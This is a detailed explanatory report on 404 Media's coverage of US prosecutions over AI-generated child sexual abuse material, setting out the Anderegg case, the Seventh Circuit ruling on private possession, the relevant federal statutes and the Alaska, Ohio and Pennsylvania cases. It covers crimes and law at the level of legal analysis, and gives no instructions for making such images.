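# 404 Media's reporting on prosecutions over AI-generated child sexual abuse material

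## How 404 Media covers these cases, and the law behind the charges

Since 2024 the technology news site 404 Media has followed criminal prosecutions in the United States over AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a term that has largely replaced "child pornography", which is still used in federal statutes. The defendants have admitted to, or are accused of, using image-generating software to make sexual pictures of children. Some of the pictures show children who do not exist, and others were made from ordinary photographs of real people. The case against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man whom the FBI arrested in May 2024, has gone furthest in the courts and led to an appeal ruling in August 2026 on private possession of such images. American law treats a picture of a real child quite differently from a picture of an invented one, so much of what prosecutors can charge and have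 to prove depends on the kind of image.

### The two outlets

Samantha Cole, Jason Koebler, Joseph Cox and Emanuel Maiberg founded 404 Media after working together at Motherboard, Vice's technology site. They announced it as a company "created, owned, written, edited by four journalists" and intended to fund it through readers' support. Cole, who wrote the outlet's stories on the Wisconsin, Ohio and Pennsylvania cases, covers sexuality, the adult industry, online culture and AI. According to 404 Media, she has also written a book on how sex and the internet changed each other. Her colleagues credit her as the first journalist to uncover deepfakes, in 2017.

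404 Media reported several of the stories with Court Watch, a small subscriber-funded site that covers federal court filings. Its editor, Seamus Hughes, is a researcher at the University of Nebraska Omaha. He and the reporter Peter Beck search PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system, for new cases that nobody else has noticed. They say PACER holds more than 319 million case files and charges them thousands of dollars a quarter. In a joint story, each outlet credits the other. This method probably tilts the coverage toward federal cases and the first days of a prosecution, because PACER holds federal records and the search is for new filings. Cases that county prosecutors bring in state court are easier to miss.

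The main stories are these:

- **20 May 2024.** 404 Media's *FBI Arrests Man For Generating AI Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, on the Wisconsin arrest. Readers need a free sign-up to get past the opening on 404 Media, but Court Watch carries the whole text.
- **Late May 2024.** 404 Media's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Is Not a 'Victimless Crime'*, an essay prompted by that arrest. Only the opening is open to non-members.
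- **Late December 2024.** Court Watch's *Tipster Arrested After Review of Electronics Reveals AI, VR Child Exploit Images*, a joint story on an Alaska case, open in full.
- **26 June 2025.** *A Deepfake Nightmare*, on an Ohio man, which Court Watch published under Cole's byline.
- **21 May 2026.** 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*, on a school in Pennsylvania, with a free sign-up partway through. Parents' accounts and emails supply much of this one.

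### From a report to a news story

The Wisconsin case began in October 2023, when Meta, which owns Instagram, reported an account to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for suspected child exploitation. NCMEC passes such reports, called CyberTips, to the police force or agency concerned. According to the government's account in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the opinion of the federal appeal court for the Seventh Circuit, investigators linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home, laptop and phones under a warrant. Wisconsin brought state charges in March 2024. A federal grand jury indicted him on 15 May, and the Justice Department announced the arrest on 20 May. Cole's story followed, about seven months after Meta's report.

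Other cases start with a report from a person. In Ohio, a woman who was receiving threats and fabricated sexual images of herself went to the police in Hilliard. Local officers and a county sheriff's office handled the case before the FBI did, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. In Alaska, the man who was eventually charged had first reported someone else, an airman, to Air Force investigators, according to an FBI agent's affidavit described in Military.com's *Alaska Airman Facing Federal Charges Tied to AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2024). Agents then searched the man's own phone with his consent, and what they say they found there led to his arrest.

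However a case begins, investigators usually find the AI evidence by searching a device. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, explained that so many services now make such images that investigators can rarely tell which one a person used until they have the device or the browsing history. A provider's records can also supply evidence. In a case with an adult victim, the FBI served a search warrant on X for the prompts a man had allegedly typed into its chatbot, as Court Watch and 404 Media reported in *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. No company has such records if the software runs entirely on the user's computer.

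The first public account of a case is usually a charging document, either a complaint, which rests on an investigator's sworn statement, or an indictment, which a grand jury returns after hearing the prosecution's side. Both are good evidence of whom the government has charged, under which law, and what it believes it can prove, but they don't prove that the defendant did it. They also don't settle whether a given picture is obscene, which is for a judge or jury to decide. *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, the Justice Department's announcement of Anderegg's arrest, includes a warning at the bottom that "An indictment is merely an allegation".

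A later court ruling may still rely on the government's version of the facts. The Seventh Circuit accepted the indictment's allegations as true because it was deciding a question of constitutional law. The alleged number of images also varies between documents. According to the 2024 announcement, Anderegg created "thousands of realistic images" of young children. According to a court filing that Cole quoted, the laptop held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, of which "hundreds—if not thousands" were sexual images of children. The appeal judges wrote of hundreds. These figures can be reconciled, but reporting 13,000 as the number of illegal images would overstate what prosecutors alleged.

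Coverage at this stage includes little from the defence. The Wisconsin story has half a sentence, noting that Anderegg had pleaded not guilty to the state charges, a fact Cole took from Forbes. In the Alaska story, the defendant's lawyer had not yet responded to a request for comment, and the prosecutors declined to add to their filings. This is largely because a reporter who finds a case within days of the filing does so before the defence has filed much. Anderegg's lawyers later persuaded a judge to dismiss one of the four federal counts, using an argument that does not appear in the coverage of the arrest.

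### Three kinds of image

Federal law sorts the images by their relation to a real child. At one end are photographs and videos of real children being abused. *Which U.S. Laws Address CSAM?* (2025), a guide from the anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, lists the main provisions in Title 18 of the US Code. Section 2251 makes it a crime to use a child to produce such material, and Sections 2252 and 2252A cover receiving or distributing it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the material is obscene. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect it. The justices reasoned that making the picture involves abusing a child, that circulating this permanent record adds to the harm, and that sales give people a motive to make more.

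A morphed image is an innocent picture of a real, identifiable child that someone has altered to appear sexual. Congress counts this as child pornography too, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on that part of the definition. In 2002 the justices remarked that morphed images "implicate the interests of real children", which brings them closer to the material in *Ferber*, but they did not rule on the provision because nobody in that case had challenged it. Lower federal courts have upheld convictions for such images against First Amendment challenges, as a Justice Department official pointed out in Communications Daily's *DOJ Official* (2024). A man from Hilliard was sentenced to 14 years after admitting that he had used AI to morph pictures of children he had access to, according to the Justice Department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison for using AI*. He had also distributed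 images of real abuse, so his case doesn't show what sentence morphing alone would bring. Since 2025 the Take It Down Act has made it a separate offence to publish a "digital forgery", a fabricated intimate image of an identifiable adult or child.

A wholly synthetic image, which US courts call "virtual" CSAM, depicts no actual child. In 1996 Congress tried to ban such images on the same terms as other CSAM by extending the definition of child pornography to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Its earlier decision in *Ferber* had rested on the harm to the child in the picture, and virtual images involve no such child. The 1996 ban also wasn't limited to obscene material, which the First Amendment does not protect. Congress could still ban obscene virtual images, and it did so in April 2003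 by enacting Section 1466A.

### The Miller test and Section 1466A

Obscenity has a narrower meaning in American law than in ordinary speech. The test comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), and the Justice Department's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Obscenity* sets it out in three parts, all of which the material has to meet:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
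2. By the same standards, the work depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
3. A reasonable person would find that the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The first two parts depend on the community, so two juries could in principle disagree about the same picture.

Section 1466A, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, applies this idea to depictions of children. It covers a visual depiction "of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and its definitions include computer-generated pictures. The first of its two branches requires that the picture show a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and be obscene. Prosecutors charged Anderegg under this branch. The second covers a shorter list of graphic acts and requires only that the picture lack serious value, which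 is the third part of the *Miller* test. Under subsection (c), the minor need not "actually exist".

The government must also show a link to interstate or foreign commerce. This is seldom hard, because it is enough that someone made the picture with materials that had crossed a state line. A person charged with simple possession has a defence if they had fewer than three such pictures and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The Justice Department's guide gives a range of five to 20 years in prison for a first offence, but this is a simplification, because the statute sets the penalty for simple possession in a different clause from the one for production and distribution.

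Subsection (c) is why prosecutors turn to Section 1466A when no real child is involved. In the Wisconsin case, the government concedes that the charged images don't depict an actual child and can't be linked to one, which rules out the ordinary child pornography statutes. Under Section 1466A, however, prosecutors must prove obscenity. The official quoted by Communications Daily thought this was workable: "We have the federal criminal tools that we need." Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar, was less certain in a 2024 overview of the law. She expected generated images to soon become indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse, with major implications for the legal regime. The Seventh Circuit now describes the two as "virtually indistinguishable".

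Prosecutors can also use Section 1466A when an image shows a real child, so a charge under it doesn't mean that no real child was depicted. The Ohio defendant pleaded guilty to producing obscene visual representations of child sexual abuse, and prosecutors said he had made images of "both real victims and animated persons".

### How many cases and how many reports

Prosecutors have so far brought few cases under the Take It Down Act, the newest of these laws. In *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck found at least three defendants charged under it by July 2026. That count includes cases with adult victims and excludes prosecutions under older statutes, such as Anderegg's. The 2003 act that created Section 1466A requires the Attorney General to report to Congress every two years on federal enforcement in this area, but it does not require a separate figure for AI.

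CyberTips run to far larger numbers, and they are easy to misread. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The last figure breaks down roughly as follows:

| Reports linked to generative AI, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| From Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users engaging with or altering an existing CSAM file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
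| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000+ |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |

Amazon filed 1.1 million of the reports, nearly three quarters of the total, and they gave investigators nothing to act on. At least 12,000 reports came from firms that had found CSAM in their training data, the pictures and text from which AI models learn. The true number may be much higher, because NCMEC does not give the origin of the material Amazon reported. Such finds show that abuse images got into a dataset, but they do not identify anyone who used an AI generator.

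The three categories that concern users' conduct with abuse imagery total about 182,000 reports. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), gives the same number as the count of "actionable" reports. The category closest to the Wisconsin charges has 7,000. These figures count reports, and one person can be the subject of several. For example, multiple CyberTips alerted a county task force to the Hilliard man who received 14 years.

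Companies also leave much AI-generated material unlabeled. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted reports had labeled just over 11,000. NCMEC also counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified by it or others in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

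## The Wisconsin case: the arrest and the ruling on private possession

Cole based the story of the Wisconsin arrest on the Justice Department's announcement and court filings. Prosecutors alleged that Steven Anderegg, a 42-year-old from Holmen, had made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run on their own computer. They also alleged that he had written to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram, told him how he made the images and sent him several.

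Prosecutors also wrote in one court filing that Anderegg had "actively cultivated an online community of like-minded offenders" on Instagram and Telegram, where he could show off his pictures. In the separate state case, a sheriff's deputy had sworn that Anderegg took requests from others online. Neither claim is charged separately in the federal case. Its only distribution count covers a single day, so a jury could convict Anderegg on every federal count without deciding whether this community existed.

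He pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which are two counts of exposing a child to harmful material and one count of sexual contact with a child under 13. The federal indictment has no equivalent of the sexual contact charge.

Cole's account closely follows the Justice Department's release except on who did the police work. The 404 Media story opens with the FBI arresting Anderegg and later refers to an FBI press release. The release came from the Justice Department, which named Wisconsin's Division of Criminal Investigation as the investigating agency and did not mention the FBI. FBI agents may still have made the arrest, since the department did not say who did. Cole also called this one of the first known cases in which the FBI had charged someone with using AI to make such material, but prosecutors and grand juries bring federal charges, not the FBI.

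### The four counts

The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) is three pages long and never mentions AI. The grand jury charged Anderegg with four offences involving obscene material, and the details about Stable Diffusion come from other documents.

| Count | Alleged conduct | Approximate dates | Law | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Producing an obscene depiction of a minor | 20 October to 28 December 2023 | Section 1466A(a)(1) | Stands |
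| 2 | Distributing one | 7 October 2023 | Section 1466A(a)(1) | Stands |
| 3 | Transferring obscene matter to a person under 16 | 7 October 2023 | Section 1470 | Stands |
| 4 | Possessing an obscene depiction of a minor | 20 October 2023 to 22 February 2024 | Section 1466A(b)(1) | Dismissed |

The grand jury charged count 3 under Section 1470, a general ban on sending obscene material to children under 16, though the appeal judges later cited Section 1466A for that count as well. Section 1470 applies whether the picture shows a child or an adult. The dates show that the production count concerns pictures made after the ones Anderegg allegedly sent to the boy.

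Conviction on all four counts would carry between five and 70 years in prison. The five-year minimum comes from the production and distribution counts, so he still faces it without the possession count. When the department announced the case, Nicole Argentieri, then head of its Criminal Division, promised to hold accountable those who "possess, produce, or distribute" AI-generated CSAM. A 1969 Supreme Court decision became an obstacle to the possession charge.

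### Four Supreme Court decisions and a gap between them

Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss the possession count under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). In that case, police found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, and a Georgia court convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. The justices accepted that states have broad power over obscenity, but held that this power does not extend to "mere possession" in a person's own home. They rejected Georgia's claim that it had a right to protect the man's mind from what he watched. In a footnote, they said a government might have compelling reasons to ban private possession of some other kinds of material.

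*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who had sold two films of boys to an undercover officer. New York's highest court had overturned his conviction because the state's law also covered material that was not obscene, possibly including medical books. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that such material need not be obscene to be banned if the child is real. The justices cited the harm to the child and the "exceedingly modest" value of such images.

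Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court applied this reasoning to possession at home. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in the defendant's house, and he invoked *Stanley*. The justices distinguished that case, saying that Ohio was trying to protect the children in the pictures by destroying the market for them, whereas Georgia had wanted to control what a man thinks. They added that offenders use such pictures to seduce other children.

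Both decisions depend on there being a child in the picture, so the Court would not extend them to virtual images when it struck down the 1996 ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). None of the four decisions deals directly with a person who keeps an obscene picture of an invented child at home:

| Material | May the government punish possession at home? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene material in general | No | *Stanley* |
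| Images of a real child, obscene or not | Yes | *Osborne* |
| Images of no actual child, not obscene | No | *Free Speech Coalition* |
| Images of no actual child, obscene | No, in the Seventh Circuit | *Anderegg* |

Judge James Peterson of the federal trial court in western Wisconsin dismissed the possession count in February 2025 and kept the other three. The government appealed immediately, before any trial. A three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit heard the argument on 30 October 2025 and affirmed the dismissal on 25 August 2026, in an opinion by Judge Lee. The panel decided that *Stanley* would cover Anderegg's alleged conduct if the images counted as ordinary obscenity. It then asked whether the government had reasons as strong as Ohio's in *Osborne* for treating the images differently.

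### The government's arguments

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply. Section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, and prosecutors planned to prove it by showing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. They argued that the possession count therefore punished him for using interstate commerce to get obscene images, which *Stanley* does not protect. The right in *Stanley* is narrow, and in the 1970s the Supreme Court refused to extend it to selling or transporting obscene material, or even to importing it for private use.

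The appeal judges replied that those cases all involved material in transit, and prosecutors had conceded at oral argument that for this count they would rely only on what Anderegg had at home. The judges saw the commerce requirement mostly as a way to give the federal government jurisdiction, with little bearing on what makes the conduct wrong. Peterson had already observed that the film reels in *Stanley* almost certainly crossed state lines too.

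Prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. They cited *United States v. Williams* (2008), in which the Supreme Court wrote that the government may not criminalise mere possession of "obscene material involving adults". The judges thought this put too much weight on the last two words, and read the sentence as contrasting ordinary obscenity with images of real children. *Stanley* had depended on where the man kept his films, not on what they showed.

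The government used its other four arguments to try to establish a compelling interest in banning these images even at home. It had made all four unsuccessfully in *Free Speech Coalition*.

The argument about grooming was the closest to the alleged facts. The judges accepted that abusers use obscene images to groom children, and that realistic generated pictures may become more dangerous than the cartoons and video games the Supreme Court had in mind in 2002. But they had to follow the Court's decision that year that the government cannot ban material for adults on the grounds that it might reach children. Prosecutors can also address grooming more directly, because sending such a picture to a child is itself a crime, and Anderegg is charged with it in count 3.

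The government also feared that using generated images makes sex with children seem normal to the user and so puts real children at risk. In 2002 the Supreme Court had said that a ban would need a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, which left open the possibility that new evidence could justify one. But the judges said the government only repeated its arguments from 2001, and they quoted the old and new briefs to show how similar they were. They also looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

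Another argument was that banning private possession of generated images would shrink the market for real ones. The Supreme Court had called this implausible in 2002, reasoning that if buyers treated the two as interchangeable, few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a real child when they could sell generated images instead. The Seventh Circuit repeated this reasoning without examining whether the market works, or ever worked, that way.

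Changes in technology have strengthened the government's argument about proof more than its other arguments. Generated images increasingly look like photographs, so the government said it would struggle to prove that a particular picture showed a real child. It said people who possess images of real abuse might escape conviction, and investigators would lose time looking for children who do not exist. The Supreme Court had rejected an earlier version of this argument, reasoning that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. The appeal judges had "some misgivings" about applying that answer in 2026, but they considered themselves bound by it until the Supreme Court changes its position.

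The government had one reason to think that the Supreme Court's 2002 answers should not settle the matter. The 1996 ban covered pictures that were not obscene, so the justices were protecting material that people could lawfully make and sell. The courts are assuming that Anderegg's images are obscene, and the Constitution protects only the possession of obscene images at home. The judges noted this difference and replied that the government was still relying on reasons the justices had rejected. That is correct, but the Supreme Court could decide that the same reasons count for more when the material has so little protection.

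### The concurrence

Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined. They agreed that the precedents decided the case, but said that courts "would benefit from additional guidance" from the Supreme Court if a suitable case came up. The third judge on the panel, Judge Pryor, did not join it.

Lee noted that two justices had anticipated the problem in 2002. Sandra Day O'Connor warned that advancing technology would soon make it all but impossible to enforce the laws against real abuse images. Clarence Thomas wrote that if this happened, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of otherwise lawful speech. As evidence that it may now have happened, Lee cited NCMEC's statement that even images of invented children strain police resources and make it harder to identify real victims. He also cited a warning that offenders can make a photograph of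 real abuse look computer-generated. The concurrence raises one issue that the government had not: generators learn from existing pictures and could therefore increase the demand for real abuse images.

This material came from congressional testimony, advocacy groups and law journals. The prosecutors had not presented it to the trial court, and Lee acknowledged that the record was too thin to decide such questions. Government lawyers who want a different result in the next case will need to build a better record.

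### How far the ruling reaches

The Seventh Circuit ruled only on Anderegg's possession at home of obscene images that depicted no actual child. He had brought an as-applied challenge, in which a court considers only whether a law is valid on the facts of one case, so Section 1466A and its possession clause still stand. The decision does not protect images of real abuse, which *Osborne* still governs, and it does not settle the law on morphed images. It binds federal trial courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but courts elsewhere can disagree with it.

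Even within those states, few people may benefit from the ruling, because generating an image also counts as producing it, and downloading one counts as receiving it. Section 1466A punishes production and receipt more heavily than possession, with a five-year minimum sentence. The ruling matters most when prosecutors can prove that a person had the files but not how the person got them. Anderegg allegedly made the images on his own laptop, so the production count covers much of the same conduct as the possession count.

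A defendant might argue that making a picture at home, only for private use, should have the same protection as keeping it there. The Seventh Circuit did not address this argument because the appeal concerned only the possession count. Anderegg could raise it in a later appeal if a jury convicts him on count 1.

### The Eighth Circuit's cases

The Eighth Circuit, a neighbouring appeal court, has twice sided with the government on Section 1466A. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), three judges upheld the conviction of an Arkansas man who had three obscene anime images on his computer. He argued that the law was unconstitutional in his case because the images showed no real children. The judges answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. They relied on *United States v. Buie*, a 2019 decision in which the same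 court had upheld the possession clause at issue in Wisconsin.

This probably does not conflict directly with the Wisconsin ruling. The jury had convicted Seaton of receiving the images, not of possessing them, and the Supreme Court has said that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to have someone supply it. The Eighth Circuit did not discuss *Stanley*. In *Buie*, the defendant had brought a facial challenge, which attacks the law as a whole and not just its use against one person. A law can survive a facial challenge and still be invalid in particular circumstances, such as those in Wisconsin. The Fourth Circuit took a similar approach in *United States v. Whorley* (2008), distinguishing *Stanley* by focusing on the movement of obscene material through commerce.

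The courts do differ in tone. The Eighth Circuit's statement about real and fictional children has no exception for the home, and a trial judge there could quote it against a defendant like Anderegg. The *Seaton* opinion is unpublished, however, so it does not bind later panels. An Eighth Circuit case would show whether the two courts really disagree if it involved a possession charge, images of invented children and an argument based on *Stanley*.

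### The Supreme Court

Seaton, a former Little Rock police officer, took his case to the Supreme Court in March 2026. His seven-year sentence also covers a conviction for possessing images of real children. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), argued that obscenity is a weak safeguard because most jurors will find any sexual picture of a child offensive. If so, prosecutors could use Section 1466A to punish much of the material that the Court protected in 2002. This is a serious objection to the statute, and it applies to generated images as much as to drawings.

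Even so, the petition would have been poorly suited to resolving the questions in the Wisconsin case. Hall and Carpenter did not cite *Stanley*, and they carefully distinguished their client's cartoons from AI images. They agreed that the government might have an interest in prosecuting AI images because people may be unable to tell them from photographs. On 27 March, the government told the Court in the Solicitor General's *Waiver* (2026) that it would not respond unless asked. The Court almost never takes a case without first requesting a response.

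The Anderegg ruling presents the question more cleanly, and the Supreme Court often steps in when a lower court finds a federal law unconstitutional, even in part. Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, want the justices to revisit this area of law. Lyons (2026) argued in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the Court in 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM on this scale, and that its reasoning at least deserves reconsideration. Calvert (2026) wrote in November, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, that the ruling shows that the justices need to clarify the law on obscenity and child pornography.

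The government normally has 90 days to ask for Supreme Court review. In this case that period ended on 23 November 2026, unless it got an extension or asked the Seventh Circuit to rehear the case.

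## The Alaska, Ohio and Pennsylvania cases: when real children are involved

Anderegg could rely on *Stanley* because the government conceded that no real child appears in the images it charged. Other people in 404 Media's coverage had recordings of real abuse, or allegedly used AI on ordinary pictures of children from their own town or school. When real children are involved, prosecutors have more laws to choose from, and defendants usually can't use the argument that succeeded in Wisconsin.

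### Alaska: a tip about someone else

On 13 August 2024 Anthaney O'Connor, of Anchorage, told the authorities that an airman he had met on a dating site was sexually interested in children. He gave them two abuse images that the airman had sent him, and text messages in which the two men discussed viewing such material together. Because of those messages, investigators asked to search all of O'Connor's phone, according to the Justice Department's *Anchorage man sentenced to 5 years for receiving child pornography*.

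The phone contained messages in which O'Connor claimed he could make virtual-reality abuse material from pictures the airman had taken of real children in his community. Court Watch, in its joint story with 404 Media, cited an example from the complaint in which the airman allegedly sent a picture of a child in a grocery store and O'Connor allegedly offered to use it for $200. The phone also held six AI-generated or cartoon drawings, alongside images of real abuse. Agents searched O'Connor's home that December and found hard drives hidden in a vent. He told them he had downloaded AI material and that the "real" images had come with it unintentionally. In all, he had 32 images and three videos.

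The joint story opens by stating that the phone search turned up "virtual reality images of minors", but the allegations it then describes concern only an offer to make such images. The Justice Department's later account likewise mentions only O'Connor's claims about what he could do.

In January 2025 a grand jury indicted O'Connor on one count each of distributing, receiving and possessing child pornography. He pleaded guilty to the receipt count on 31 July 2025, and by June 2026 a judge had sentenced him to 5.8 years in prison, followed by 20 years of supervised release. The sentence is close to the five-year minimum for receipt, although the judge stressed his "significant criminal history". In a separate case, the airman pleaded guilty to distribution and received a 10-year sentence.

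The department said O'Connor was sentenced for receiving child pornography "as well as creating" AI-generated images, but he was convicted only of receipt. No court has convicted him of generating an image or making anything in virtual reality, though a judge can consider other conduct at sentencing. His case is therefore weak evidence of how courts treat generated images, but better evidence that investigators who look for such images may find recordings of real abuse on the same devices.

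### Ohio: from a misdemeanour to 15 years

The case against James Strahler began as a local harassment complaint. In January 2025 a woman went to the police in Hilliard after almost two weeks of threatening messages, some with real nude pictures of her and some with fabricated ones. Strahler, a former boyfriend, had been offering her sympathy as a friend. Police questioned him two days later and he admitted sending the messages, Beck wrote in Court Watch. They could charge him only with misdemeanours because Ohio had no sextortion law at the time, Kristen Winter, a detective on the case, explained in A&E Crime + Investigation's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted*.

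A protection order barred Strahler from contacting the woman, but in April one of her co-workers began to receive the images. Police searched his phone and found that he had targeted other women. He had sent fabricated sexual images to them and their mothers, and had threatened to circulate the images unless he received real ones. Officers arrested him on 12 June 2025, and federal prosecutors filed charges on 23 June. Cole's story for Court Watch followed three days later. At that point he was accused of making deepfakes of former girlfriends, their fathers and their children.

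A grand jury indicted Strahler on four counts, and he pleaded guilty to all of them. Beck dates the plea to 14 July 2026, but the Justice Department announced it on 7 April. Strahler admitted harassing at least six women. He also admitted producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse by putting the faces of boys from his community onto other people's bodies, and posting the results online.

Those are morphed images, and prosecutors could probably have charged them as child pornography, but they used Section 1466A instead. They have not explained the choice, but the section also covers the "animated persons" in his other pictures, and his guilty plea meant they did not have to prove obscenity to a jury. The same office did use child pornography charges against the Hilliard man who received 14 years, and both of his convictions were for those offences.

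A judge later sentenced Strahler to 15 years. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated "abuse images" on his devices. This figure seems to combine two numbers from the prosecutors: more than 700 images that Strahler had created and posted, and another 2,400 images and videos on his phone that investigators had flagged as showing nudity, morphed CSAM or violence. Some of the 2,400 may have been ordinary nude pictures of adults, so the total is not a count of illegal images of children.

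### What the Take It Down Act added

Both 404 Media's headline and the prosecutors gave the new law a leading role. Dominick Gerace, the US Attorney, said that "thanks to this new law" his office could show offenders they would not get away with it, as WHIO-TV reported. The penalties tell a different story:

| Offence | Counts | Usual maximum per count |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a digital forgery of an adult | 1 | 2 years |
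| Cyberstalking | 2 | 5 years |
| Producing an obscene depiction of a minor (Section 1466A) | 1 | 20 years, with a minimum of 5 |

The five-year figure for stalking comes from the Justice Department in another Ohio case. Consecutive maximum sentences for the forgery and both stalking counts would have totaled 12 years, so at least three of the 15 years must come from the production count, which could have supported the whole sentence alone. The new law also had a limited role because it could not apply to anything Strahler published before President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, less than four weeks before Strahler's arrest.

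The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online, whether the image is authentic or a digital forgery. If the person in a forgery is an adult, prosecutors have to show that:

- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
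- the defendant meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

If the forgery shows a minor, consent is irrelevant. Prosecutors must instead prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is three years. Threatening to publish a forgery is also an offence, punishable by up to 18 months if it shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a minor.

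However, Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* excludes from the offence images that already count as child pornography or fall under Section 1466A. The offence therefore did not cover Strahler's pictures of the boys, and his forgery count concerned adults. For minors, the Act probably matters most for nude images that show no sexual conduct, which the older statutes may not cover. The exclusion also keeps the offence, with its three-year cap, from becoming a lighter alternative for more serious material.

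Two parts of the definition remain largely untested. A digital forgery has to be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole. The first Ohio victim could tell that some of the images were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched, and a defendant might argue that such crude fakes do not qualify. Because of Strahler's plea, no jury had to consider that argument. Congress also left "publish" undefined. A court could decide that sending a picture to one other person is not publishing it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) pointed out.

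Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required websites and apps that mainly host material from their users to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this. The removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", not digital forgeries, so platforms could argue that fakes are exempt. The Congressional Research Service thought a court might well reject that reading, because the Act defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction.

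### Pennsylvania: when the suspect is a classmate

On 2 December 2025, five first-year girls at Radnor High School, near Philadelphia, heard that a male classmate had made sexual videos of them. 404 Media reported that he had paid for an app from Apple's App Store and allegedly used it to put the girls' faces onto nude bodies. The article drew on messages between the boy and his friends, in which he wrote that he had spent $250.

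Neither the girls nor their parents ever saw the videos. The parents wrote to the school the next morning, and administrators interviewed students and contacted the police and child welfare authorities that day, according to the district. Police later told parents that the boy had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in bikinis, but that he had deleted the app and the videos were not on his phone. The parents did not believe this was all he had made, and one girl had heard she was naked in the videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) reported that police also told the parents they had not subpoenaed the app's maker or any social media company.

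The district and the police then made public statements that are hard to reconcile. On 16 January the district told families that a student had used an app to make classmates' photos "move and dance", and that no evidence shared with the police showed "anything inappropriate or any other related crime". On 23 January the police announced that they had charged a juvenile with harassment after investigating possible "non-consensual sexualized imagery of numerous juveniles". A district spokesperson said the police had helped write the district's message. The police chief declined to explain the difference. Parents challenged the school board over it in February, and board members began discussing whether to add AI to the district's rules on bullying and harassment, according to CBS News' *A juvenile was charged in an AI-generated image case in Radnor Township*.

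Nobody has publicly established what the videos showed. Investigators never recovered one, and harassment is the only charge the police have announced. 404 Media describes the girls as targets of AI-generated CSAM. That may be accurate, and the boy's friends seemed to think his parents would be furious.

The school and the police each had reasons for caution. According to one of the mothers, the principal told one family that the school had no authority over students' phones and that the family would have to ask the police for a search. District officials also stressed that the boy had acted outside school hours. This is a weaker excuse if he was sending at least some of the messages on a school-issued device, as he told his friends. The school could presumably have examined its own device without a warrant for his phone.

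A nearby case suggests what a subpoena might have changed. Parents said that in March 2025 a middle school in the Council Rock district waited five days to tell the police about AI-generated nude images of students. Police then used a subpoena to get images from Snapchat and learned of a second boy and a total of 11 victims. They charged both boys with unlawfully disseminating sexually explicit material. Parents said a juvenile court found both delinquent, the juvenile equivalent of a conviction. Snapchat might have had nothing useful in the Radnor case, but the police could not find out without a subpoena.

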